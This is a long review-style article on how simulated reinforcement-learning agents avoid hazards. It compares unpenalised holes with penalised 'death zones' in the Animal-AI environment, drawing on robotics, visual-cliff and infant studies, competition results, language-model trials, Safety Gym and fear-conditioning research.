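The agent also can't judge the depth of a distant hole. The lowest line of sight that clears the near edge meets the far wall at a depth of hw/d. From five units away, the camera therefore shows only the top 0.1 units of the far wall, however deep the hole is. Moving closer reveals more of the wall, but a level camera with a 60-degree view can't see the ground within 0.87 units, so it shows at most the top 0.58 units. If the hole is one unit deep, the agent never sees the bottom before it falls in.

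A flat red patch the same size as the hole spans the same angle, but its colour makes it easier to see. Even a quarter of a pixel of red can tint that pixel, while the far wall of a hole may look much like the floor around it. Death zones in the current Animal-AI are even easier to see because they stand up from the floor. At a distance of ten units, a block one unit tall would fill about six pixels, over twenty times as many as the hole.

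Distance sensors widen the difference, since a level ray that misses a hole should hit a standing block. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz mention only left and right when they describe how their rays spread, which suggests that the rays are level. But the rays start from the creature's eye, so they might dip towards the ground when its body pitches forward.

### Real robots and negative obstacles

Holes, ditches and cliffs, which engineers call negative obstacles, are hard for robots to detect because of their geometry. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) explains that the ground in front of a drop hides it from a vehicle's sensors, and that the drop covers fewer pixels than a wall or a person would. A vehicle moving at speed is often too close to stop by the time it detects the drop.

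Even a slow approach takes planning. Some vehicles can drive down ramps steeper than 45 degrees, so an edge isn't necessarily dangerous for them. The vehicle has to approach from an angle that lets it see whether the edge leads to a ramp or a fatal drop.

Most mobile robots map their surroundings with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected light. *Real-Time Freespace Segmentation on Autonomous Robots for Detection of Obstacles and Drop-Offs* (2019) notes that researchers have done far less work on detecting drop-offs than standing obstacles. Drop-offs are hard to detect partly because the scanner may get no reflection from a hole, so the robot's software has to infer the hole from missing data.

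*Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) describes one method, which adds artificial points to the shadowed area so that software for detecting steep surfaces registers a sudden change in height. The method usually marks only the part of the hole nearest the robot. Measurement noise can also leave small gaps in the data for ordinary ground, which the method may turn into false obstacles.

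*STEP* (2023), a navigation system for robots in an underground exploration competition, had the same trouble with false alarms. It looks for patches where the laser gets no returns and no obstacle, small step or upward slope explains why. When a robot turned a corner from a narrow passage into a new room, it detected holes that weren't there because the laser hadn't yet covered the floor. The designers therefore made the software wait until the robot had viewed a patch for long enough and from different positions before labeling it a hole.

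All this supports the realism claim, since a simulated hole reproduces a difficulty that real robots face and a red floor mostly removes it. But the difficulty is in seeing the hole. If an agent with a 64-pixel camera walks into a hole it could hardly see, we can infer little about what it has learned about danger.

### Animals at the edge of a drop

The best-known experiment on avoiding drops is the visual cliff, a glass-covered table used by the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk. On the shallow side, a patterned surface lies directly beneath the glass. On the deep side, the pattern lies several feet further down, so an animal sees a drop but can't fall. *The "Visual Cliff"* (Scientific American, 1960) reported that all the species tested by then seemed able to avoid a sharp drop as soon as they could move about.

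*The Visual Cliff's Forgotten Menagerie* (2015), a history of the experiment, says that researchers tested rats first and also tested chicks, turtles, lambs, goats, pigs, kittens, dogs and monkeys, though textbooks tend to focus on the babies. Even three-quarters of the aquatic turtles preferred the shallow side, according to the magazine Nautilus.

Gibson and Walk expected rats raised in the dark to wander onto both sides, but the rats consistently avoided the deep side, according to the Feminist Voices biography *Eleanor J Gibson*. The biography also reports that 27 of 36 crawling infants left the centre of the table when their mothers called, and only three of them crawled onto the deep side.

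Other animals needed some experience. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that kittens kept in the dark for their first 27 days went onto the deep side as often as the shallow one, but behaved like ordinary kittens after a week in the light. It also reports that repeated trials didn't teach animals that the glass was safe. A reinforcement-learning agent that kept finding food on the deep side would presumably learn this quickly, since crossing the glass carries no penalty.

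The glass has drawbacks as a test. Karasik and colleagues discuss a follow-up in which mothers stood on the far side and made fearful faces. None of the 17 infants in that condition crossed all the way, and researchers took this as avoidance. But 11 of them had gone over the edge onto the glass before turning back, and would have fallen at a real drop.

In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, Shang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested fear with a real drop. They put adult mice new to the apparatus on an open platform 20 centimetres square and 30 centimetres off the ground. The mice crept to the edge with their hind feet well back, stretched their heads over it, withdrew and often trembled. Trembling became noticeable at a height of about 10 centimetres, and fear levelled off above about 20. In the dark, fear didn't vary with height.

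The mice seem to have detected the drop by looking over the edge, since they didn't show the cycle of retreat and trembling on a platform of the same height with transparent walls. An agent with a fixed, level camera can't look over an edge this way. But one eye was enough for the mice, so Animal-AI's single camera is not in itself an obstacle.

The mice were afraid on their first exposure and did not need to fall to develop that fear. A second exposure, even 30 days later, frightened them more.

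The elevated plus maze works on the same principle. *Balancing consistency and flexibility* describes a typical one for rats. Four arms, each 52 centimetres long and 10 wide, meet at a small central platform 60 centimetres above the ground. Two opposite arms have walls 30 centimetres high, while the other two have only a 4-millimetre lip for grip. The experimenter puts a rat in the centre and records how often it enters each kind of arm and how long it spends there.

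Rats and mice generally prefer the enclosed arms. *Free versus forced exposure to an elevated plus-maze* confirms that this preference is natural in rodents rather than learned on their first visit to the maze. It also warns against reading too much into entries to the open arms, since an animal placed in the maze by the experimenter may enter them looking for a way out.

The time animals spend on the open arms also varies with their state. *The use of a plus-maze to measure anxiety in the mouse* reports that alcohol and two anti-anxiety drugs increased the share of time mice spent there, and that caffeine and two other anxiety-causing drugs reduced it.

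Death zones are an awkward substitute for these open arms, although Beyret and colleagues had elevated mazes in mind for the zones. An animal can walk out onto an open arm, look around and come back, so a death zone is more like the drop beside the arm. A hot zone would be closer to the arm, and changing the size of its penalty could simulate the drug's effect.

### Infants don't seem to learn by falling

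Human infants start out much less cautious than goats or mice, so they might seem a better model for an agent that learns from its mistakes. Anderson, Campos and colleagues report in *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (2013) that infants who have just started crawling will go over the edge of a bed or a staircase if nobody stops them. They begin to avoid drops within two to four weeks. Adolph recounts that on the visual cliff, only 35% of infants with about 11 days of crawling experience avoided the deep side, compared with 65% of those with about 41 days.

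Six-month-olds who can't yet crawl stretch out their hands when lowered towards the shallow side, but not when lowered towards the deep side. They can see the difference before they become wary of the deep side, so better eyesight doesn't explain the change.

Adolph's gap experiment directly tested whether infants learn from falling and getting hurt. When an infant fell on the first attempt at a given gap distance, the experimenter presented the same gap on the next trial, and in 88% of these repeats the infant tried to cross it again. The falls did seem unpleasant, since most infants fussed a little afterwards.

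The same infants fell on 19% of trials with risky gaps when sitting and on 61% when crawling. They had an average of 104 days of experience with sitting and 45 with crawling. Six of the 19 infants attempted every gap while crawling, including the one 90 centimetres wide. Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 other infants and a new apparatus, and eight of them fell into the 90-centimetre gap when crawling but not when sitting.

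She had already found the same pattern on slopes. Infants in their first weeks of crawling plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. By their last weeks of crawling, they slid down these slopes or refused to go. When they began to walk, they tried to walk straight down the slopes they had just learned to avoid. Infants who hadn't practised on laboratory slopes behaved much like those who had, so practice with the hazard itself didn't make the difference.

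Adolph concludes that infants learn from ordinary, uneventful movement. Each posture involves different muscles, a different view and a different range of sway, and infants gradually learn how far they can lean before they lose their balance. They can then use this knowledge at a slope or gap they have never seen. In an hour, a typical 14-month-old takes over 2,000 steps and falls about 15 times, usually without harm.

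Anderson and colleagues also rule out falls as the crucial factor, but they explain the change differently. As infants move around, they come to rely on the way the scene flows past their eyes to sense their own movement and keep their balance. At the edge of a drop, these visual cues weaken and the infant feels unsteady. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues instead that researchers have confused avoidance with fear. Infants may stay back without fear, simply because they can tell that they can't get down.

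Psychologists also disagree about how much of infants' learning carries over from crawling to walking. In Karasik and colleagues' experiment, new walkers tried to walk off a 90-centimetre drop on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and on 30% when their mothers told them not to. Experienced crawlers of the same age rarely tried to go over the edge.

Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, found more continuity between crawling and walking. They tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers on a 75-centimetre platform, with a safety harness instead of an adult at the infant's side. The walkers who avoided the drop tended to have crawled for longer, but how long they had been walking made no clear difference.

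Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Burnay and colleagues gave each infant one trial at each edge, whereas Karasik and colleagues gave dozens of trials at changing heights. A single trial is closer to an unexpected encounter with a cliff, but many trials give a better estimate of what each infant can do. Neither result suggests that infants have to fall off edges to learn to avoid them.

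### An agent that starts with no fear of heights

A newly initialised neural network has neither a goat's inherited avoidance nor an infant's months of practice at keeping its balance. If its designers give it only a reward for food, it has to fall into holes, probably many times, before it learns to avoid them. This may work, but it isn't how any of the animals above came to avoid drops.

One could defend the penalty floor as a substitute for inherited aversion. Animals that avoided cliffs survived to have offspring, and their descendants avoid cliffs without having to fall off one. An agent has no ancestors, so its designers supply the aversion as a penalty of −1. On this view, a hole without a penalty leaves out what a species would have inherited. The analogy is imperfect because the agent isn't born with the aversion and has to touch the red floor to discover the penalty.

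The infant studies suggest a different experiment, in which a researcher trains the four-legged agent to walk on ordinary ground without holes and then places it in front of one. Articulated Animal AI would allow this, because users can choose which levels to include in training. They would have to leave out L4 and the trench level, as well as the memory level with its hole and the two levels that pick their layouts at random from all the others.

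An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would probably walk into the hole, because its training would not have linked edges with lower reward. An agent that had also learned to predict whether its next step would land on solid ground might do better. Learning to make that prediction would be closer to Adolph's account of infants than any number of training falls, but further tests would be needed to show that the agent is cautious.

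Starting without fear can also be useful, at least for infants, who have parents to catch them. *Early Experience and Emotional Development* summarises evidence that wariness of heights depends on experience of moving around, including artificial experience in a baby walker. Researchers at Berkeley and Doshisha University trained some infants who couldn't yet crawl to drive a small motorised cart. They suggest that infants benefit from becoming wary late because they explore more when they worry less about the consequences, as the Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights* reports. By contrast, the robots that Chen and colleagues trained halted in front of stepping stones.

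### The case for penalty floors

A penalty floor lets the experimenter set the exact penalty for contact. To study how an agent trades danger against food, a researcher can vary the amount of food and keep the penalty constant, or write a version of the simulator with a different penalty. With an unpenalised hole, the amount an agent loses by falling in changes as the agent improves.

A fixed penalty also makes different bodies easier to compare, because a ball and a four-legged creature both lose 1 when they touch a death zone. The danger of a hole depends on the body, since a larger creature might be able to climb out of a hole that traps a smaller one. This dependence makes holes realistic, but it also makes them less useful for comparing bodies.

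Penalty floors are also simpler to interpret. Beyret and colleagues draw three principles from research on animal cognition. The animal must already have the basic abilities that a task requires, such as moving around and wanting the food. It must need the skill under study to succeed. The experimenter must remove or control for anything else that could affect the result.

Testing a four-legged agent at a hole can easily violate these principles. If the agent falls in, it may not have seen the hole, it may not have learned that holes are bad, or it may have chosen a safe route and then stumbled. Animal-AI's simple ball avoids much of this ambiguity, but this advantage comes more from the body than from the penalty floor, since a four-legged agent could stumble onto a red patch too. Adolph addressed this by measuring what each infant could physically manage and judging the infant's choices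 against that limit. The same procedure would work for a simulated creature, but it takes dozens of trials per agent.

A fixed penalty even resembles the way toddlers treat falls. Kretch and Adolph studied infants crossing bridges over shorter and longer drops. According to the British Psychological Society's account, the children considered how likely they were to fall but not how far. An agent facing a death zone likewise gets the same penalty however deep the drop. The mice, by contrast, became more afraid as height increased, up to about 20 centimetres.

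Not every real hazard involves a visible drop. If "realistic" means faithful to the animal laboratory, a hot zone is as realistic as a hole, because it imitates an electrified floor, which is a real hazard there.

Water is another hazard with a flat surface. Burnay and colleagues put a real drop at one end of their platform and a tub of water at the other. Infants avoided falling into the water about as well as the drop, though they spent more time exploring the water. Water is a physical hazard because the body sinks in it, but an infant has to recognise it by the look and feel of its surface, which is closer to recognising a coloured floor than the shape of a hole.

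Even the physics of a simulated hole depends on its designer, who decides how deep the hole is, how steep and slippery its sides are, and whether a fall ends the episode. A creature might climb out of a shallow hole with sloping sides in a few seconds and lose almost nothing, but it might stay in a hole with vertical sides until time runs out. The simulator would compute the fall correctly in both cases, but the designer's choices would determine how much the creature loses by falling.

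## How well do agents avoid penalty floors?

The two best agents from Animal-AI's 2019 competition did about as well as an average child on a few tasks with penalty floors. Most other agents did much worse, including one that had been trained on a third of the test arenas. The scores are hard to interpret because they are based on total reward, not on whether the agent touched the hazard. The Safety Gym benchmark counts contacts separately, but its designers only required agents to keep the count under a limit.

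### What the avoidance level contains

The avoidance level has 90 arenas, made up of 30 tasks with three variants each. The variants differ in details such as where the agent starts or how large the food is. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues write in the 2025 journal version of their paper on the simulator that food generally lies around penalised objects, and the agent has to steer carefully to reach it.

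The tasks include a zigzag route around two death zones, a T-shaped maze with red floor where the agent can choose either arm, and a narrow bridge with red on both sides. In another task, a large piece of food is on the far side of a hot zone, and the agent can reach a small piece directly.

In the hot-zone task, avoiding the coloured floor may be a mistake. Suppose the time limit is 250 steps, the large food is worth 3, the small food is worth 1, and crossing the orange floor takes 20 steps. Crossing reduces the agent's reward by about 0.8, but the large food is worth 2 more than the small food, so the agent should cross. If the pass mark requires the large food, an agent that avoids all coloured floor will fail the test.

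Penalty floors also appear in other levels. Level 7 includes red areas that the agent must get around while the lights occasionally go out. In one level 8 task, food rolls out of a red area and behind a wall. Level 10 has a version of the trap-tube test, in which the agent must choose which block to push. Pushing the wrong block knocks the food into a death zone, where the agent can't fetch it without ending the episode.

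### What a failed test means

Because passing depends on total reward, an agent can fail without going near the hazard. For example, an arena might have one piece of green food worth 1, a time limit of 250 steps and a pass mark of 0.

| What the agent does | Total reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the food halfway through the episode | 0.5 | Pass |
| Stays on safe floor until time runs out | −1 | Fail |
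| Touches a death zone halfway through | −1.5 | Fail |
| Spends 20 steps on a hot zone and reaches the food halfway through | −0.2 to −0.3 | Fail |

An agent that never moves avoids the hazard but gets the same result as one that rolls straight onto it. Human players also see the same picture of a dying face at the end of an episode whether they ate too little, ate bad fruit or entered a death zone, according to the preprint of the paper by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues.

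In this arena, a pass is more informative than a failure. Touching the death zone ends the episode, so an agent that passes can't have touched it.

That inference fails when there are several pieces of food. Suppose an arena has three gold spheres worth 1 each. One agent eats two and rolls onto the red just before time runs out, which leaves it with about 0. Another eats one sphere, never goes near the red, and also finishes on 0, so both pass if the pass mark is low enough.

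Researchers could tell these cases apart because the software can record the agent's position and reward at every step. The Animal-AI comparisons below use passes and points instead.

### The 2019 competition

Developers submitted 61 agents to the Animal-AI Olympics, most of which used deep reinforcement learning, sometimes with hand-coded additions. An agent called Trrrrr won, and one called ironbar came second. Both used customised versions of PPO and took images of 84 × 84 pixels as input. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million, in arenas their developers had designed. Trrrrr's developers also rewarded it for moving upwards, so it looked for ramps.

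Crosby and colleagues also provided a hand-coded baseline that steers by pixel colour. Because it learns nothing, it is a useful standard for the avoidance level. With the default colours, a rule such as "turn towards green and away from red" would be enough to get past a red patch that lies off to one side, so a network that passes such a task may have learned no more than that rule.

The same rule would work poorly when the red lies directly between the agent and the food. Turning away from the red also takes the food out of view, and turning back brings both into view. To get around the patch, the agent has to remember where the food is or plan a route, so the zigzag task is a better test than a single patch in an open arena.

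Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later wrote a different hand-coded agent that uses 45 rays spread over the 60 degrees in front of it. It heads for food when a ray hits it, and if it gets stuck, it moves forward while turning left or right at random. Rays remove the need to interpret colour, but the preprint lists death zones, hot zones and bad food as a single category of things they can detect. On this level, an agent that relies on rays alone therefore can't distinguish a floor that it may cross quickly from one that ends the episode.

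### Thirty agents and 52 children

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) had children play some of the competition's tests in a web browser. They drew four tasks at random from each level and used one variant of each, 40 in all. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 finished all of them. The researchers removed seven who had done badly on the first level, partly to exclude children whose browser might have crashed. Of the 58 agents with usable data, 30 passed a similar filter, which was meant to remove agents that couldn't reliably reach a piece of food. These 30 are therefore roughly the better half of the field.

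To compare tasks with different amounts of food, the researchers converted points to a scale from 0 to 1. Children averaged 0.61 and agents 0.34 over the 40 tasks. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which test finding food in the open and making simple choices. Children did much better on all eight other levels, including avoidance.

Avoidance wasn't among the agents' worst levels, though. Those were static obstacles, generalisation, object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning, and none of the 30 agents averaged a pass on any of them.

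The picture changes when the two top agents are compared with the average child on the four avoidance tasks.

| Avoidance task | Trrrrr | ironbar | Average child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag around two death zones | Succeeded | Succeeded | Did considerably worse than both agents |
| T-maze with red floor | Failed | Succeeded | Close to the pass mark |
| Bridge across red floor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Close to the pass mark |
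| Large food across a hot zone, or small food nearby | Succeeded | Did poorly | Succeeded |

Each agent succeeded on three of four tasks, and both beat the average child on the zigzag. The children therefore outperformed the typical competition entry on this level, but not the best ones.

The results cover only four avoidance tasks, with a single variant of each per agent. In another part of the same study, Trrrrr did well in a maze with a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but very poorly when the agent and the food swapped places. The untested variants of the avoidance tasks might have produced similar reversals.

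The agents were also inconsistent with red objects in other levels, and it is hard to find a general rule about red that fits their results. In an arena with ten yellow fruit to collect and ten red ones to avoid, ironbar did considerably better than the average child, and Trrrrr did considerably worse. But when the choice was between one red fruit on the left and one green fruit on the right, Trrrrr did very well and ironbar did badly. When the lights went on and off, both agents got around a small red area, but only ironbar got around a large one.

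#### How fair was the comparison?

The children probably knew the rules before they began. They watched a two-minute video that explained the game, and they could repeat some practice rounds as often as they liked. Mecattaf and colleagues later wrote a worked example for language models to convey the same information as the video, and it warns against stepping in the red zone at all. A child who had heard this warning only had to follow it, whereas the competition's agents had to discover the rule by losing reward, or their developers had to code it in.

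Children also had twice as long for each task, to make up for slower reactions and the difficulty of seeing the arena on a home computer. If this doubled the simulator's time limit T, it halved the penalty per step on both ordinary and orange floor. A long detour around a hazard would then have taken half as many points from a child as from an agent that took the same number of steps.

Other differences favoured the agents. They received their own speed as numbers, while children had to read it from a display. Children who often played games with a joystick tended to do better, but age made no clear difference. Whether a child stayed off the red floor probably depended partly on skill with the controls. Still, at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so all of them were possible for a person using a keyboard.

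### Practice on the test arenas

The competition's agents had no access to the tests beforehand. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues gave two newer agents an easier task by training them on the tests. One used standard PPO, and the other used Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment and had recently set the state of the art in Minecraft. Both received images of 64 × 64 pixels.

Training had eleven stages. The first contained one variant of each food-retrieval task, and each of the next nine added one variant of every task from the next level. The agents spent two million steps on each of these ten stages and five million on the last, which contained all 300 training arenas, for a total of 25 million. The researchers then tested the agents on all 900 arenas, including the 300 from training.

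Dreamer-v3 scored above chance on food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling (the level where the lights go out), but not on avoidance. PPO stayed at or near chance on most levels. Chance is the score of an agent that repeatedly picks one of the nine actions at random and takes it for about five steps.

One possible reason is that 25 million steps leave little practice for any one task. Avoidance tasks entered the training at the fourth stage, where they made up a quarter of the arenas, and their share shrank to a tenth by the end. If every arena had received an equal share of the steps, all the avoidance tasks together would have received

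2 million × (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/10) + 5 million × 1/10 ≈ 2.7 million steps,

or about 90,000 per task. At 250 steps per episode, that is 360 attempts at each. The real share was probably smaller, because the agents cycled through the arenas and a death zone cuts an episode short. An agent that keeps touching the red gets fewer steps in which to learn how to go around it.

But ironbar trained for only 20 million steps and did much better overall, without access to the tests. Its developers had designed training arenas for the purpose, which suggests that the choice of arenas mattered more than the number of steps. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues leave open whether a better curriculum would have helped.

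Their paper shows the pass rates for each level in a chart without printing the numbers. It does print a statistical model of passing and failing, from which one can work out approximate rates. The model starts from the odds that the random agent passes a food-retrieval task, which are 0.048, and multiplies them by one factor for the level and another for the agent. For avoidance, the level factor is 0.956. For Dreamer-v3, the agent factor is 6.54, so its odds of passing an avoidance task are

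0.048 × 0.956 × 6.54 ≈ 0.30,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.30/1.30, or 23%. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Agent | Factor for the agent | Implied pass rate on avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.62 | 3% |
| Random actions | 1 | 4% |
| Hand-coded agent with rays | 6.16 | 22% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.54 | 23% |
| ironbar | 21.9 | 50% |
| Trrrrr | 22.1 | 51% |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 47.2 | 69% |

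These rates are rough because the model gives each agent the same factor on every level, so it can't represent an agent that is good at finding food but bad at avoiding hazards. Dreamer-v3 may well be such an agent. The model estimates its avoidance rate at five times the random agent's, but the description of the chart doesn't put it above chance there, so the 23% is probably too high. The model also ranks children above Trrrrr and ironbar on every level, although both agents beat children on food retrieval.

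The paper describes children as 47 times more likely to pass than chance, but 47 is a ratio of odds. Their probability of passing, 69%, is roughly 16 times the 4% expected by chance.

The factor of 0.956 for avoidance is close to 1, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Taken together, the children and agents were about as likely to pass an avoidance task as one with food in an open arena. This doesn't rule out that penalty floors add difficulty, because pass marks vary from task to task, and a food-retrieval task with a demanding mark could be as hard to pass as an avoidance task with a lenient one.

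### Language models that had been warned

Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted each task three times, for 12 trials per level. The models date from the first half of 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Mecattaf and colleagues told each language model in its instructions that it would die if it ran into red lava or a red ball, so it didn't have to learn about the red floor from reward. They also warned it that it could fall into an empty hole and be trapped. The main instructions don't cover orange floor, so the models attempted the hot-zone task without knowing what the orange meant.

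The models still had very low pass rates on avoidance, where they fell short of the ten best competition agents. They completed some tasks on the first two levels and had scattered successes on levels 5, 6 and 8.

Twelve trials are too few to measure a low pass rate precisely. If a model had failed all 12, its true pass rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%, assuming the trials were independent. But three attempts at the same task by the same model, with its randomness set as low as possible, are not independent.

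The controls were also unsuited to moving near a hazard. A competition agent chose a new action at every time step, but a language model wrote a command such as "go forward 10" or "turn right 45 degrees" and received a new image only after the agent had carried it out. If the agent drifted towards the red on the way, the model couldn't correct its course.

The instructions made fine steering even harder. Models were told not to turn by less than 25 degrees, so a small correction took two turns in opposite directions. They were also advised to go further than the apparent distance to the food, for instance 15 steps for food that seemed 10 steps away, which is sensible on open floor but dangerous when there is red behind the food. Momentum carried the agent slightly further. Each episode allowed at most 30 commands, which discouraged models from approaching hazards in small moves.

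Mecattaf and colleagues recognise most of these problems. They report that models often almost lined up with the food and then narrowly missed it, and they suggest that controlling the agent may be harder than the reasoning that some tasks are meant to test. After a miss in an open arena, the agent needs only a few more commands to recover, but a miss on a narrow bridge ends the episode. The low avoidance scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the danger.

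In a second experiment, the researchers added the worked example, which showed and explained both kinds of floor. It made no notable difference overall. But they ran this experiment only on the first three levels, because the models had scored close to zero on the later ones, so it provides no evidence about avoidance.

### Counting contacts in Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym at OpenAI in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It scores reward and safety cost separately. A simulated robot moves around a flat area and earns reward for tasks such as reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box. The objects called "hazards" are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through. Doing so adds to the cost but doesn't affect the robot's body. Pillars are solid, so a robot that hits one incurs a cost and also has to stop or go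 around.

In this terminology, the hazards are penalty floors and the pillars are physical obstacles. The Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, keeps this arrangement.

Touching a circle doesn't end the episode, so the circles are more like hot zones than death zones. A robot that reaches many goals by driving through the circles gets a high reward and a high cost, while one that stands still on safe ground gets neither. Animal-AI would score each robot only as a pass or a failure.

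Ray and colleagues compared constrained algorithms with ordinary ones, which ignore the cost. The ordinary algorithms earned the most reward but incurred high costs. Methods that adjust the weight of the cost during training kept it close to the limit but earned less reward. Constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method designed to stay within the limit throughout training, often exceeded it.

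The cost limit in these experiments was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and each step had a cost of either 0 or 1. A robot could therefore spend one step in 40 on a hazard in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. An agent that touched a death zone once per episode would fail nearly every Animal-AI test that contained one, so staying within the cost limit doesn't show that an agent would avoid death zones in Animal-AI.

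In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) used Safety Gym to test something closer to an inherited aversion. They trained a second neural network, the instinct, to detect dangerous situations and override the main policy with a safer action. They trained it on a task where mistakes did no harm, then transferred it to new tasks, where the main policy learned with the instinct in place from the start. This combination violated the safety constraints far less often during training than an ordinary agent did, and eventually performed the tasks about as well.

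## How well do agents avoid hazards that are physical or carry no penalty?

Researchers have studied these hazards with very different bodies, tasks and algorithms, so their results don't directly compare holes with penalty floors. Legged robots did best, crossing gaps almost every time in simulation and usually on hardware, but their designers also penalised steps near the edge. In an evolution simulation, creatures became attracted to harmful pits. Agents walking beside a street almost never reached their goal, and agents facing a robotic predator took risks that mice avoided.

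The hazards themselves were also built from different parts.

| Hazard | Penalty on contact | Ends the episode? | Physical effect | What the agent can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pits in an evolution simulation | None, unless one evolves | Only if the creature runs out of energy | Loss of 10 units of energy | Distance to the pit |
| Street beside a pavement | None | Yes | None | The street, in a camera image |
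| Robotic predator | −1 | Not stated | None in simulation, an air blast for real mice | The predator, when in view |
| Gap in front of a humanoid robot | None for the fall, but one for feet near edges | Yes | Fall | Shape of the ground, from a depth camera |
| Gap in front of a four-legged robot | None for the fall, but a small one for feet near edges | Yes, once a foot drops 20 cm | Fall | Height of the ground, from a laser scanner |

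### Pits that creatures evolved to approach

One argument for penalty floors is that the penalty replaces an aversion an animal would inherit. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested whether such an aversion would evolve.

The simulated creatures are discs that push themselves around a walled square and eat food, which grows back at random locations. Each item of food adds 1 unit of energy, while moving and staying alive use energy. A creature's risk of dying rises sharply as its energy runs low, and it dies if its energy falls below zero. Once it has 20 to 30 units, it is likely to reproduce.

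Most of the simulations include predators, but one version has stationary pits instead. A creature that runs into a pit loses 10 units of energy, as much as it gains from ten items of food. Its sensors measure the distance to objects within 120 degrees in front of it, so it can detect a pit before reaching it.

Each creature learns to move during its own lifetime, using PPO. It starts with a random neural network because offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. They do inherit the weights that determine what they find rewarding, with random changes that are usually small but occasionally large. The reward at each step is

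w_eat·n + 0.01·w_act·m + 0.1·w_agent·a + 0.1·w_pit·p

where n is the number of food items eaten and m is how hard the creature pushes, as a share of its maximum. The last two terms depend on how close the nearest other creature (a) and the nearest pit (p) are, from 0 when out of range to 1 on contact.

This formula doesn't include the energy lost in a collision, so hitting a pit carries no penalty unless w_pit evolves to be negative. With a weight of −10, for example, touching a pit would subtract 1 from the reward on every step, and coming close would subtract somewhat less. The evolved weight would then act as something like a penalty floor around the pit.

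Kanagawa and Doya ran the pit version seven times, with initial weights close to zero, and the population survived in five runs. In all five, w_pit evolved to be positive rather than negative, so the creatures earned reward for being near pits. The paper plots the weight for each run but doesn't give the values.

This seems to be because food built up around the pits. Food grew back evenly across the square, but most creatures gathered away from the pits and ate what grew there, so a creature with a positive w_pit went where the uneaten food was. In an earlier version of the study, creatures with higher pit weights had more offspring, even though more than 80% of all creatures died by running into pits.

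These two results are compatible because evolution favours offspring rather than long lives. A collision drains 10 units of energy, so feeding near a pit gains energy on average if it brings in more than ten extra items of food per collision. A creature with fewer than 10 units left dies when it collides, but it may already have reproduced. Also, every creature dies of something, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much the pits shortened lives.

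Avoidance was partly self-defeating here because the more creatures stayed away from a pit, the more food collected beside it for the next visitor. This feedback doesn't occur in an Animal-AI arena, where a single agent starts each episode with fresh food.

Creatures could earn most of the reward by staying close to a pit without touching it, so a positive weight also doesn't mean that they gained anything by hitting one. But the reward was highest on contact, which gave them no reason to keep a safe distance.

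Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting played an important role in the evolution of fear. In their main experiment with predators, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators in three of five runs and a positive one in the other two. The weight became more negative when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily.

However, the earlier version also included predators whose reward weights couldn't evolve. They hunted badly, yet prey evolved fear of them more consistently than of the better hunters, so skilled hunting can't be the whole explanation. Pits also differ from predators in other ways: they stay still, they often don't kill on contact, and food builds up around them. Repeating the experiment with no food near the pits would help separate these explanations.

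### A fear signal learned from examples

Designers can also supply a fear signal themselves, without attaching a penalty to the hazard. Researchers have tried this in Farama's *Sidewalk*, a task in the Miniworld simulator. The agent stands on a pavement next to a street and has to reach an object. It sees a colour image 80 pixels wide and 60 high, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. Reaching the object earns

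1 − 0.2 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

so any success is worth at least 0.8. Walking into the street ends the episode, with no penalty. The street is therefore equivalent to an unpenalised hole that ends the episode, which is a weak signal for an agent that hasn't yet learned to reach the goal.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) treat the street as a model of death because the agent gets no feedback from entering it. They wanted the agent to learn from examples instead, much as a child learns from a parent's warning not to touch a hot stove. Their method has four steps.

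1. The researchers make 38 short recordings in which the agent approaches the street within three actions. They make another 38 in which it takes three actions that don't lead towards the street.
2. They train a memory network to tell the two sets apart. The network converts a sequence of images into an encoding, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with encodings in its memory. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two encodings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The network uses the closest matches to estimate the probability that the sequence is dangerous.
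3. While the agent explores, the network evaluates its most recent images after every step. If the estimated probability is above a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward in proportion to it.
4. PPO trains the agent on the sum of this fear signal and the ordinary reward.

The memory network is an adapted LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The adaptation lets it combine images with the lists of numbers it has read from memory.

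Sequences have an advantage over single images here. The street may be in view while the agent is walking safely along the pavement, so one image doesn't show whether the agent is heading into danger. To test whether sequences help, Sanchez and colleagues also trained agents with a fear signal based on only the last image of each example. Another group of agents used PPO with no fear signal.

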